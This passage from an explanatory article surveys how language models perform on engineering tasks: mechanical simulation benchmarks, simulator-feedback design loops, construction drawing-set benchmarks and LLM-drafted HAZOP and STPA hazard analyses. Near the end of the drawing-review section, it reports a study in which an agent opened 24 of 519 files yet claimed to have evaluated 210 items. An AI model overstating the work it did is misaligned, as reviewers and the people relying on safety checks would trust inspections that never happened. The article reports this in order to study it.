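More than a third of the failures from the best eight open-weight models were crashes, which users notice, compared with about one in thirty for Claude Opus 4.8. As with the schematics, better models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their remaining errors were hard to see.

Gerstmayr and colleagues describe the 17.1% as hard-to-detect physical or kinematic errors (kinematic errors concern how the parts can move). The predicted motion was wrong somewhat less often than that. Positions matched the expert's in 77.5% of attempts, 4.5 points more than the share that passed overall, so about a quarter of the 17.1% moved correctly and failed on something else, such as a stored value or the initial selection of components. A wrong value can still do harm later. If a body doesn't turn in the test, an error in its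 inertia won't matter until somebody reuses the model for a machine in which the body does turn.

When five open-weight models worked without reasoning, wrong attachment points, wrong masses or inertias, and wrong joint and spring settings each made up about 19% of the errors. Reasoning reduced the attachment errors by about two thirds and the mass and inertia errors by three quarters, but the joint and spring errors by only 29%. Wrong loads made up less than 1% of the errors, probably because the descriptions state the loads, whereas on a real project somebody has to decide what they are.

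Flexible assemblies were harder, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 65.4% of them right. One of these tasks is to stand a flexible table on the ground. The part's description puts the table's origin at the centre of the tabletop, so the assembly script has to raise it by the height of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many language models raised it by the height of the legs alone. If the legs were 70 centimetres long and the top 4 centimetres thick, the feet would be 2 centimetres below the ground. A reviewer who checked only the table as a part would miss this error, because it is in the assembly script. The models made the table itself correctly more than half the time, but the assembly succeeded in only 32.5% of attempts.

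The human references also contained errors. Gerstmayr and colleagues manually reviewed the tasks that the best proprietary models had failed and corrected task descriptions and expert scripts over several rounds. They report that the best model uncovered roughly as many human errors as it makes on the rigid-body tasks. But they searched only where a model and the reference disagreed, so they would have missed any error the two shared.

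### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a solver has solved its equations correctly. Validation checks that they are the right equations for the real object, with the right supports, loads and joints. MecEng's rigid-body tasks test validation almost entirely, using the expert's script in place of the real object. The marking program copies the solver settings from the expert's script into the generated one, so both simulations solve their equations the same way.

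For a structure under a steady load, the solver looks for displacements $u$ that satisfy

$$K u = f$$

The matrix $K$ contains the stiffness of the structure, including its joints and supports, and $f$ contains the loads. The solver can verify its answer $u$ by comparing $Ku$ with $f$. But it cannot check $K$ and $f$ themselves, because the simulation model is its only information about the structure. It stops only if the equations have no unique solution, for example because a beam has so few supports that it could drift away.

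Suppose a floor beam spans 6 metres and can resist a bending moment of 48 kilonewton-metres. (The numbers are invented.) The simulation model has both ends rigidly fixed and a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre. In the building, the ends sit on brackets that let them rotate, and partition walls that the model leaves out raise the load to 11.5. For a load $w$ per metre and a span $L$, the largest bending moment is $wL^2/12$ with fixed ends and $wL^2/8$ with ends that can rotate. The safety factors are:

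| | 10 kN per metre | 11.5 kN per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ends | 1.60 | 1.39 |
| Ends that can rotate | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The beam holds with either error alone but fails with both. All four versions of the model run, and in each one the forces at the supports add up exactly to the modeled load. Checking the beam's sag doesn't help either if the check uses the same simulation. Fixed ends reduce the calculated sag to a fifth of its value with ends that rotate, so the beam appears far stiffer than it is. To find the errors, a reviewer has to compare the modeled supports with the drawing of the brackets and the modeled load with the floor plan.

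### The loss of Sleipner A

Verification can fail too. In August 1991, engineers were lowering the concrete base of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. A wall cracked, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank.

The base was a cluster of tall hollow cells. Where three cells met, they left a roughly triangular shaft open to the sea, and the water in it pressed outwards on its walls. This produced shear, a force that tends to slice through a wall, and the shear was greatest at the ends of each wall.

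The designers had calculated the shear by finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into a mesh of small blocks and solves the equations for all of them together. Near the ends of these walls, the mesh was too coarse and its blocks were badly shaped, so the analysis understated the shear by almost half. The designers used this value to decide how much concrete and steel the walls needed, and as a result the walls were too weak.

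Steel reinforcing bars with a plate at each end ran across the joints between the walls, but they were also too short to anchor properly in the concrete on the far side. Investigators attributed the failure to the combination of the two errors. With the correct shear, the designers would have specified thicker walls or more steel, and longer bars would have given the joint some of the strength it lacked.

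Hand calculations after the loss showed how far off the computed shear was. The method needs no mesh, because the two ends of a wall must together resist the full force of the water. As an example with round numbers, not the platform's dimensions, a strip of wall 1 metre high and 4 metres wide might be under 60 metres of water. The water presses on it with about 600 kilonewtons per square metre, or 2,400 kilonewtons in total, so each end carries 1,200. If a computer analysis gives 650 at each end, it has left out 1,100 kilonewtons of the load.

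Neither this calculation nor a finer mesh would have revealed the short bars, because the analysis treated the walls as a uniform elastic material and did not include the bars. Finding the short bars required checking the reinforcement drawings against the forces in the joint.

### Repeated feedback from a simulator

A simulator can still help a language model correct a design, as long as the error affects something the simulator calculates. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, tested this with EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures and analog circuits. A program simulates each design and scores it against the requirements. The best language model in the study, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the tasks on average, but developers have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are out of date.

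On 71 of the tasks, the researchers gave four models their previous design along with its score, measurements and error logs, and asked for a better one. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%. Extra attempts may account for some of the gain, since o3's results varied between attempts at the same task. Of the tasks it passed at least once in three separate tries, it passed only 61% all three times. After ten rounds, the models still failed the analog circuit tasks, which no model had passed in the main test.

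Guo and colleagues also labelled the errors of three models by hand. These are the shares for the two that they report in full:

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Violation of a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Textbook solution not adapted to the task | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Invented content, such as a false equation | 12.4% | 13.2% |
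| Wrong calculation | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A calculator alone would have fixed few of these designs. Simulator feedback works best for violations of stated constraints, because the program can report which limit the design broke and by how much. It can also expose missing knowledge if that gap makes the design perform badly.

The feedback in this experiment was unusually good because it came from the same program that graded the final design. Engineers had written that program around a complete set of requirements, and a reference design proved they could be met. On a real project, the requirements may be incomplete. If nobody has listed strong wind as a load, the simulator passes the design without testing for wind, and the feedback loop ends.

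### Parts that fit the stated load

*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for mechanical parts. The input is a load case, which specifies where the part is held, which forces act on it and how much space it may fill. One language model agent plans the part and another writes the code that generates its shape. A third reviews the geometry, and a fourth runs a finite-element analysis and reports where the stress is too high or the material is unnecessary. The agents can read the results of the physical checks but cannot change them. They have up to ten rounds to reach a safety factor between 2 and 5.

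With finite-element feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59.0%) were in that range, compared with 6 of 27 (22.2%) when the agents could judge the part only by its appearance. Much of the improvement came from removing excess material. The share of each model's designs with a safety factor above 5 was 50% to 80% without the feedback and 18% to 33% with it. The share below 2, which matters more for safety, fell from 28.6% to 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed at 25.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These shares come from small samples.

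The loop can catch a disconnected part, a shape that leaves the allowed space, and a section too thin for the stated force. It cannot catch an error in the load case, because it takes the forces and supports as given. It can also make such an error more dangerous by trimming spare material. If the real force is twice the stated one, an overbuilt bracket with a safety factor of 8 still has a factor of 4, but a bracket trimmed to a factor of 2 is left with a factor of 1, which is no margin.

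Berger and colleagues also define the safety factor by the stress at which the metal yields under a steady force. A part can have the right safety factor by this definition and still fail, because a thin strut can buckle well below that stress and repeated loading can crack a part that a single load would not harm.

### Three layers of verification

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs beams, trusses and frames, with checks divided into layers. The system relies on outside checks because earlier research found that language models correct their own reasoning unreliably without new information.

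The first layer tests the solver on ten standard problems. The answers must agree with textbook formulas within 1%, or with a separate finite-element program within 2% or 3%. This is verification in the strict sense, which looks for errors in the calculation itself. The standard problems are much simpler than an oil platform, though, so passing them does not show that the mesh is fine enough for a complicated joint.

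The second layer checks before each run that the simulation model has nodes, that at least one node is restrained in at least one direction, and that the loads are in place. It also draws a preview and asks the user to confirm the dimensions, supports and loads. The automatic checks would accept the floor beam with the wrong ends because fixed ends count as supports. Only the user's confirmation could catch that error. A script gave the confirmation in the tests, so they did not measure how often a person would notice the error.

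The third layer compares the calculated stress and sag with limits such as those in the building code. If the design breaks a limit, the language model receives feedback on which one and by how much, and tries again up to ten times.

In 440 runs over 44 test cases, compliance rose from 56.8% without the loop to 98.6% with it. The 56.8% depends heavily on the choice of cases, because without the loop every simply supported and cantilever beam complied and no truss or frame did. Adding more agents without the loop made no difference. With the loop, about six runs ended without a compliant design, all of them frames whose layout needed changing. The system marked these runs as failed, which is much safer than handing over a design with a hidden violation.

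The 98.6% compliance figure comes from the system's own checker, which also guided the repairs. A load that the language model misread at the start would pass through the simulation and the code check without causing a violation. The loop also reduced the average minimum safety factor from 10.4 to 6.7, partly by trimming oversized sections. This saves material, and the margin is still large on paper, but it leaves less room for input errors.

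### Leaving the calculation to verified tools

Engineers can also avoid having the language model do the calculations. *DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested this approach at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. An agent reads the company's written procedure, inspects the input files and writes the code that connects the tools. Tools the company has already verified do the engineering calculations, and an engineer reviews the result.

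The task was to check a structure at the rear of an engine against new loads from the engine's manufacturer. The new delivery used a different file format and different names for the points where the loads act, both of which would make a conventional script fail. Two other changes would cause no error message. The forces were in imperial units, and the manufacturer had asked for a 4% increase in all forces along one axis. A tool that reads 1,000 pounds-force as 1,000 newtons understates the load by a factor of more than four. Leaving out the 4% increase is the kind of small error that accumulates.

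The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, handled all four differences correctly in ten out of ten runs, according to the company's expert. When instructed to stop if the inputs did not match the procedure, it also did so in all ten runs. Ten successes are encouraging but leave considerable uncertainty. Pradas Gómez and colleagues calculate the lowest success rate compatible with $k$ successes in a row, at 95% confidence, as $0.05^{1/k}$, which is 0.74 for ten runs. Showing a success rate of at least 99% would take 299 runs without a failure, and the result would still apply only to this task with these files and tools.

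This arrangement can catch conflicts between the inputs and the written instructions. The 4% increase was in the task description, so the agent could check the files against it. The geometry, mesh and method came from earlier work, and if one of them contained a wrong support, the verified tools would correctly calculate results for the wrong model. The company's documents could also be wrong or contradict each other. During development, two of them specified different settings for the same computer, and the researchers had to correct this before the final test. They did not test the agent on a larger collection of conflicting documents, where they expect it to do worse.

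The engineer's review is meant to catch what the agent and the tools miss. In the trial, one engineer delegated the whole task and checked the files at the end, while another went through it step by step, and both got the right answer. But during development, Pradas Gómez and colleagues noticed that they checked less carefully once a second agent had approved a result. They were more tempted to accept it, and they read the conclusion before examining how the first agent had reached it.

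## Generated drawing sets: values that disagree between sheets

A construction crew builds from a drawing set, tens to hundreds of sheets that specify every dimension and quantity in a project, down to individual reinforcing bars. A plan shows the structure from above, a section shows it as if cut through, and a schedule is a table of items such as bars or doors with their sizes and numbers. A single concrete slab appears on all three: the plan gives its width, the section shows where the steel lies inside it, and the bar schedule lists the number and length of bars to order.

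Some values, such as the thickness of a slab, appear on several sheets and must be the same on each. Others are calculated from other values, such as the number of bars, which depends on the slab's width and the distance between bars. When a designer changes the width, all the values that depend on it must change too. An engineer can find an outdated copy of a value by comparing two sheets, but finding an outdated bar count requires redoing the calculation. If nobody redoes it, the supplier delivers the wrong number of bars shown on the schedule, and the crew installs them.

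### Redrawing old sheets and designing new ones

*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on drawings from real infrastructure projects. The drawing tasks use 232 pages of bridge and tunnel drawings, with a median of 523 lines, labels and other objects per page. The models write code that produces an editable computer-aided design (CAD) file, and can compare a preview with the original before they submit.

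These tasks have three levels. At the first level, the model gets one printed page and rebuilds the file behind it. At the second, it rebuilds a set of 5 to 14 pages, and the same member must have the same dimensions and bar numbers on every page. At the third, it designs a new page from a similar existing one, prints of other pages in the set, and one or more new parameters. In one of the 19 design tasks, an approach slab, which carries the road onto a bridge, widens from 325 to 350 centimetres, so the model has to recalculate the bar counts, the bar lengths, the schedule and the table of materials.

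A deterministic program scores each file against the designers' version. It samples points along every line and counts those within a millimetre of the right place. Labels and dimensions must be within 6 millimetres of their correct place on the page and contain the same numbers as the designers' version. The program also checks layers, which make up 40% of the page score. Layers are named groups, such as "reinforcement", that let an engineer select or hide all objects of one kind.

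Zheng and colleagues tested the scorer by planting ten kinds of fault in correct files. Every fault in the content lowered the score, while moving the whole page by 3 millimetres barely changed it. Putting objects on the wrong layers lowered the score most, even though it leaves the printed page unchanged. A wrong digit in a tenth of the dimensions lowered it less. This weighting makes sense for a file that engineers will edit, but it makes the page score a poor guide to whether a drawing is safe to build from.

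### What happened to the values that had to change

For the design tasks, Zheng and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the values that had to change were right on the new page:

| Model | Correct new value | Old value left in place | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 34% | 26% |

The four open-weight models got between 0% and 38% right. The two GPT-6 models usually identified when a value had to change but often miscalculated the new one. GPT-5.6 Sol left more of the old page unchanged.

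The page score rewarded that caution. The old page is neat and consistent, but it describes the wrong structure. Submitting it unchanged would still have earned an average of 64.1 points out of 100, more than GPT-6 Astra (58.1) or GPT-6.1 Sol (55.2) and almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol (65.1).

In one task, the new parameter lengthened a bar from 3,430 to 5,042 millimetres in an abutment cap, the concrete beam on top of a bridge's end support. The designers' new cap was wider and skewed. GPT-6 Astra got three kinds of bar right but kept the cap rectangular, so it calculated 7,902 millimetres for another bar that should have been 8,712. It left a fifth kind of bar unchanged. These errors made the schedule's totals wrong, because the totals depend on all of these bars.

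These percentages don't measure danger directly, because the scorer treats an error that adds steel, which wastes money, the same as one that removes steel, which reduces the safety margin. It looks for each new value anywhere on the page, so a correct number next to the wrong bar still counts. It also doesn't check whether the structure is strong enough. With only 19 tasks, the one-point difference between the GPT-6 models is too small to be meaningful, but both are far from producing a page that a crew could use without a full check.

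### A slab with 22 bars instead of 24

The slab widths in this example come from the real task, and the other numbers are invented. Bars run along the slab, with the outermost ones 5 centimetres from each edge and no more than 15 centimetres between neighbours. If $w$ is the width in centimetres, the number of bars is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{w - 2 \times 5}{15} \right\rceil + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The old slab had 315 / 15 = 21 gaps and therefore 22 bars. The new one has 340 / 15 = 22.7, which rounds up to 23 gaps and 24 bars. The drafter updates the width on the plan but leaves the old count in the schedule:

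| Sheet | Information about the slab |
|---|---|
| Plan | 350 cm wide |
| Section | Bars evenly spaced, at most 15 cm apart, 5 cm from the edges |
| Schedule | 22 bars |

A reviewer can find the error only by using all three sheets, because each sheet and each pair of sheets looks normal. The plan and the section together require 24 bars, but neither gives a bar count to compare with that. A reviewer with only the plan and the schedule doesn't know the spacing limit. The section and the schedule agree for a slab 325 centimetres wide, the slab's earlier width. Checking the arithmetic in the schedule doesn't help, because the total weight of steel is correct for 22 bars.

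If the crew spaces the 22 bars evenly, the gaps are 340 / 21 = 16.2 centimetres, and each metre of width has about 7% less steel than it would at the maximum spacing of 15 centimetres. The difference is hard to see on site. If the crew kept to 15 centimetres instead, the last bar would be 30 centimetres from the edge, and somebody would probably ask why.

The slab is unlikely to fail from this error alone. Its bending strength is roughly proportional to the amount of steel, so a safety factor of 1.6 at the maximum spacing would fall to about 1.48. But a small, unsafe error like this one, combined with four others, used up the hanger's margin.

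### Values lost when copying a set

Rebuilding an existing set should be easier than designing a new page, because the prints already show every correct value. GPT-6 Astra reproduced 85% of the values that the original set repeats across pages, and GPT-6.1 Sol reproduced 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced only 32%, and the open-weight models reproduced between 0% and 62%.

The lost values include missing values as well as contradictory ones. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt one abutment page almost perfectly as a single page, scoring 98.2, but the same page scored 76.7 as part of a 13-page set. In the set, only 26 of the page's 69 dimensions were still proper dimensions, and the model had redrawn the rest as loose lines with shortened or missing labels. A missing label is safer than a wrong one because the crew knows to ask for it.

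The models also did much less work per page when they handled a set, taking only 1.2 to 2.5 times as many steps for a whole set as for a single page. GPT-6 Astra's losses were small for sets of up to 7 pages and large for those of 11 or more. A good result on a sample page may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same model will draw that page in a full set.

### Correct facts and a wrong total

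The same benchmark separately tests whether a model can read a drawing set, which it must do to check one. Zheng and colleagues wrote 383 questions that need information from several sheets, and added about five short questions, called probes, to each. Some probes are direct requests for a value. Others identify an object, such as a girder segment, only by a detail on another sheet, such as the weight of its welds. If a model answers the probes correctly but gets the main question wrong, it has read the facts but failed to combine them.

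GPT-6 Astra answered 95.3% of the main questions correctly when it received the relevant sheets and two similar but irrelevant ones. Weaker models did worse on the main questions than on the probes. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the sheets itself, it answered 85.4% of the probes and 69.4% of the main questions correctly. This gap doesn't prove that the model had trouble combining facts, because a model that reads each fact correctly 85% of the time would read all of five independent facts correctly only 44% of the time.

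A question about trees along a road is better evidence. Two plans show the trees in groups of four. The first labels three groups of plum trees and the second shows four, but the group at the join appears on both, so the correct total is (3 + 4 − 1) × 4 = 24. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had to search a 38-page set, both opened all four relevant sheets and answered all six probes correctly, including one about which group appears twice, but still gave the total as 28. Given only the relevant sheets and a few similar ones, both answered 24.

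Four extra plum trees do no harm, but the same mistake could happen with foundation piles where two sheets overlap. An engineer who counted a group of piles twice would overestimate how much weight the foundation can carry. A reviewer who tested the model only with questions about single sheets would miss this error.

### Looking for planted errors in real documents

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find errors in construction documents. Its 196 tasks are based on drawings, specifications and other files from public-sector projects. For many of the tasks, experts planted an error by editing the text on a page, as researchers also do to test reviewers of scientific papers. For example, the experts changed a label so that it no longer matched the part it pointed to, or changed a reference so that it led to a drawing that didn't exist. They then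 compared images of the page before and after the edit to check that it blended in.

The tasks fall into three groups. Forty-three need one sheet, such as checking whether a note describes the right part. Another 89 need several sheets from one set, such as comparing the titles in the sheet list with those on the sheets. The other 64 need several documents, such as finding conflicts between a drawing and the written specification.

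Four language models attempted each task once, first with ordinary tools for searching and viewing files and then with additional tools from Nomic, a company that sells software for analysing drawings. The table averages the scores for the three types of task in each group. The first number in each cell is the score out of 100 with ordinary tools, and the second is the score with Nomic's tools:

| Model | One sheet | Several sheets | Several documents |
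|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41 / 53 | 90 / 79 | 46 / 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 / 47 | 74 / 75 | 46 / 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 / 63 | 69 / 73 | 40 / 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61 / 63 | 69 / 71 | 36 / 60 |

The models did best on the tasks that needed several sheets. Those tasks mostly involve sheet numbers, titles and references, which an agent can find by searching for text. Checking a note on a single sheet often means following a thin line from the words to the part. Of the 14 note-checking tasks, ten could be solved only by looking at the drawing, and the models averaged 5% on those. The models scored 100% on the two tasks where the text alone revealed the error.

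The agents extracted plain text from the documents in 77% of all attempts. Plain text is easy to search, but it discards the positions of the words. In the slab example, a text search would find "350" on the plan without showing whether it was the width of this slab or the one next to it.

Conflicts between drawings and specifications were harder to find. With ordinary tools, scores on that task ranged from 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 55 for GPT-5.4. Models scored lowest on reviewing submittals, the documents in which a contractor describes the products it intends to use. None scored above 23.1, even with Nomic's tools, partly because the agents reported many errors that weren't there. Mankodiya and colleagues note that professional reviewers may also disagree about what belongs in such a review, so some of these false alarms could be matters of judgement.

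The benchmark is weaker evidence about errors like the missing bars. None of its nine task types is about recalculating a quantity on one sheet from dimensions on another. The planted errors are also neat and local, and there are only 12 to 51 tasks of each type. In a type with 14 tasks, one success or failure changes the score by about 7 points, and the researchers ran each task only once.

### Whether finding the right sheet is the main problem

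Mankodiya and colleagues conclude that agents often fail because they can't find the relevant sheet or document, and that they do much better once they have it. Their main evidence is that Nomic's tools raised scores by an average of 32 points on technical questions about details, 21 on conflicts with specifications, and 19 on finding a requested drawing.

Three of the four authors work at Nomic, so the company designed the test, tested its own products with it, and found that the main problem was the one its products address. Others can check the results using the published code and tasks. But Nomic's announcement, *AEC-Bench* (2026), ranks its own agent first in all three groups, and this depends on how the scores are averaged. On the tasks with several sheets, Nomic's agent scored 88.3 and GPT-5.4 averaged 90 with ordinary tools, but the ranking combines GPT-5.4's results with those of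 the weaker GPT-5.2.

*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from Tongji University, supports part of the conclusion. It asked models 377 questions, each about a single large drawing. Giving four models enlarged sections of the drawing along with the full sheet raised their average score from 36% to 49%, so they had been missing details that were on the full sheet. The best of the 11 models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol, still answered only 53% of the questions correctly. In a sample of errors, 47% came from misjudging how parts of the drawing related to each other and 12% from misreading a local detail.

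Models also struggle to count symbols. In *AECV-Bench*, Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026) found that the best models answered up to 95% of questions about the text on drawings correctly, but their accuracy on exact counts of doors and windows was often only 40% to 55%. An agent that miscounts the doors on a plan can't tell whether the door schedule is right. The tested models were from 2025, and newer ones may count better.

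The strongest recent model, GPT-6 Astra, now has little trouble finding the relevant sheets in a drawing set of moderate size. Zheng and colleagues asked 330 of their questions twice, once with the relevant sheets supplied and once with about 30 pages to search. Astra's accuracy was 96.1% with the sheets supplied and 94.5% when it had to search. The other models lost at least three percentage points, and the smallest model fell from 40.0% to 8.2%. But large building projects can have hundreds of sheets, so searching could still become a problem for Astra.

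Review agents can also overstate how much they read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a planning task with 519 project files, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 24. It missed all three planted defects, two of them in records it never opened, yet it reported evaluating 210 items. The files were not drawings, but an agent could similarly list every sheet in a set as checked after reading only the index. Checking a log of the pages it opened would expose this, but would not have caught the error in the tree count, because both models had opened every relevant sheet.

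## Safety analyses written by AI: hazard studies and a nuclear licence chapter

Reviewers can find conflicting values by comparing sheets, but parts can be dangerous together even when all their values agree. Engineers search for such cases in a hazard analysis, which sets out how a system could reach a dangerous state and what prevents it. The analysis is a system check, and its results go into the documents that regulators use to decide whether a plant may operate. Language models now draft both the analyses and these documents. If a drafted analysis leaves out a hazard, the designers may not add protection against it, and later reviewers have no entry to check.

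### Two methods of hazard analysis

Chemical plants often use HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. A team of engineers and operators divides the plant into sections and agrees on how each one should work. They then combine quantities such as flow, level and temperature with standard guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, and other than. For "less" and "level", for example, the team asks how the level in a tank could get too low. For each such deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any changes it recommends. Four quantities and seven guide words make 28 combinations per section, although some, such as reverse temperature, are meaningless.

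STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. It starts from the way a system is controlled, because accidents can happen with every component working. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Losses: the outcomes to prevent, such as injury or fire.
2. Hazards: the states of the system that can lead to those losses.
3. Control structure: a diagram of the people and devices that control the process, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
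4. Unsafe control actions: for each command, the situations in which a controller could cause a hazard by not giving it, by giving it, by giving it too early or too late, or by stopping it too soon or continuing too long.
5. Causal scenarios: the reasons why each unsafe control action might happen.

### A heated tank with one level sensor

In this example with invented numbers, a 1,000-litre tank supplies hot water to a process that draws 20 litres a minute. A level controller opens the inlet valve when the tank holds less than 600 litres and closes it at 700. The electric heater near the bottom needs at least 200 litres to cover it and can start a fire if it runs dry. An interlock, a device that stops a machine when conditions become unsafe, therefore cuts the heater's power when the level falls below 300 litres. The controller and the interlock read the same level sensor.

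The controller and the interlock both pass their tests. When a technician lowers the water to 590 litres, the valve opens, and when the technician drains the tank to 290, the heater turns off. Later, the sensor sticks at 700 litres. The controller keeps the valve closed because the tank appears to be full. After 20 minutes the level falls below 300 litres, but the interlock still receives a reading of 700 and leaves the heater on. Five minutes later, the top of the heater is out of the water.

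The controller's designer relied on the interlock to protect the heater whenever the tank ran low, but the interlock's designer assumed that the sensor would be working then. A stuck sensor both empties the tank and disables the protection.

A HAZOP team can list the right cause and still miss the danger:

| Cause of low level | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply fails | Heater runs dry | Interlock cuts the power |
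| Tank leaks | Heater runs dry | Interlock cuts the power |
| Level sensor sticks high | Heater runs dry | Interlock cuts the power |

The safeguard in the last row does not work, but the row looks just like the others. Somebody has to check which sensor the interlock reads in order to notice the problem.

In STPA, the loss is a fire and the hazard is a heater that is on without enough water to cover it. The control structure has two controllers, each with one command that matters here. The unsafe control actions are:

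| | Interlock: cut the heater's power | Level controller: open the inlet valve |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Hazard if the water is below 200 litres | Hazard if the tank is running empty |
| Given | No hazard; the water cools | No hazard for the heater; the tank may overflow |
| Wrong time | Hazard if the heater is already dry | Hazard if the heater is already dry |
| Wrong duration | Hazard if power returns before the tank refills | Hazard if the valve closes before the tank refills |

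The causal scenarios expose the fault. If the sensor reads high, the interlock might leave the power on and the controller might leave the valve closed. A single sensor error can therefore produce both events in the first row of the table. The control structure diagram already shows two arrows leaving one sensor, but the analyst does not have to ask what happens if the information in them is wrong until the last step.

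The obvious remedy is to give the interlock its own sensor. If a sensor sticks high once in 20 years on average, a heater with a shared sensor runs dry about that often. With separate sensors, it runs dry only if the controller's sensor sticks while the interlock's is already stuck. If a technician tests the interlock once a year, a stuck sensor goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the interlock doesn't work 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of the time. The heater then runs dry 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00125 times a year, or once in 800 years. This assumes the sensors fail independently, which would be wrong if the same limescale can block both.

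STPA only works if the control structure is right. Suppose the piping diagram labels the sensor "LT-101" and the wiring sheet for the interlock calls its signal "tank level OK". An analyst who doesn't notice that both refer to the same device will draw two sensors, and the rest of the analysis will treat one shared fault as two separate, unlikely faults.

### How well language models find hazards

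Both methods are slow and repetitive, which makes them attractive to automate. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) hypothesizes that language models suit STPA because it is systematic and rule-based. The models could take over repetitive steps and help keep the entries consistent.

Tests of models working alone have been less encouraging. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They tried several ways of dividing the work between people and the model, and concluded that ChatGPT may not be reliable enough to use without human intervention. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a related method on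 their own. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, though ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive. On HAZOP, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) calls for better prompts, training on field data and stronger reasoning to make such studies more reliable and practical. The models in the two STPA studies have since had several successors, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

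*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. The models quickly produced useful candidates for engineers to consider. But in many studies they missed rare hazards, repeated entries, wrote entries too general to use, left assumptions unstated and proposed weak protective measures.

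Missing rare hazards is the most serious of these problems, because severe harm can come from unusual combinations. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give the example of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein. Besides hardware and software faults, an analyst has to consider wrong dose entries, late detection of a blocked line, misleading alarms, staff under time pressure, and patients unusually sensitive to the drug. A list of ways the pump alone can break would leave out most of these.

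The evidence for these conclusions is mostly small in scale. Twenty-six of the 90 papers discuss ideas without fully implementing them, and many others use public examples that may have been in the models' training data, so a model might be remembering a published analysis. Evidence is similarly limited for cars, where engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. *SAFARI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for these ratings, describes earlier work as mainly case studies with no large-scale test.

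The share of known hazards that a model finds doesn't show which ones it missed. In an invented example, experts list 20 hazards for a plant and a model produces 30 entries. Seventeen match the experts' list, eight are duplicates or too general, three are wrong, and two are real hazards that the experts missed. The model has found 85% of the experts' hazards and improved the list, but somebody has to read and reject 11 entries. If it found every leak and power failure but missed the shared sensor, it has covered the cases that checks of individual parts would probably catch anyway.

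### A hazard analysis of the analysis tool

Gaps can arise because a model omits a case. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that prevents some of these gaps. A language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. For each command, ordinary code then creates four slots, one for each way the command could be unsafe. The model has to fill every slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. The heated tank has two commands, so it would get the eight slots shown in the table above.

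The slots ensure that the model considers every command on its list, but not that the list is complete. A model that drew two level sensors for the tank could fill all eight slots correctly without finding the shared fault. Eight automatic checks then look for defects such as vague wording, missing links between entries and references to standards that nobody has verified, but an entry can pass all of these checks and still be wrong.

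Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on duty as controllers. They found hazards such as a report emailed with unresolved errors, or a tampered system description that influences the results. They derived 29 principles from this work, 21 for the content of an analysis and 8 for the system around it. One principle requires the tool to block the PDF and email versions of a report that fails the checks unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

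When Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 used the tool to analyse its own design, their output covered all 8 machinery principles and 18 of the 21 content principles. A weaker pair of models covered 3 of the 8 and 12 of the 21. A program counted the principles covered by searching the text for set patterns, so the figures measure which subjects the models raised, not how well they reasoned. In 20 separate adversarial tests, adding the 21 content principles to the prompt raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

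The tool can also compare analyses from different models. An early version matched entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models had given the same controller different names. The current version compares words but still misses many paraphrases. When the researchers compared meanings instead, the share of losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints that matched rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. An engineer who investigated every reported disagreement would spend much of their time on differences in wording.

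None of the study's four main findings covers how many real hazards the tool misses. Measuring that would require comparing the tool's output with an expert analysis of the same system.

### A 208-page chapter in one day

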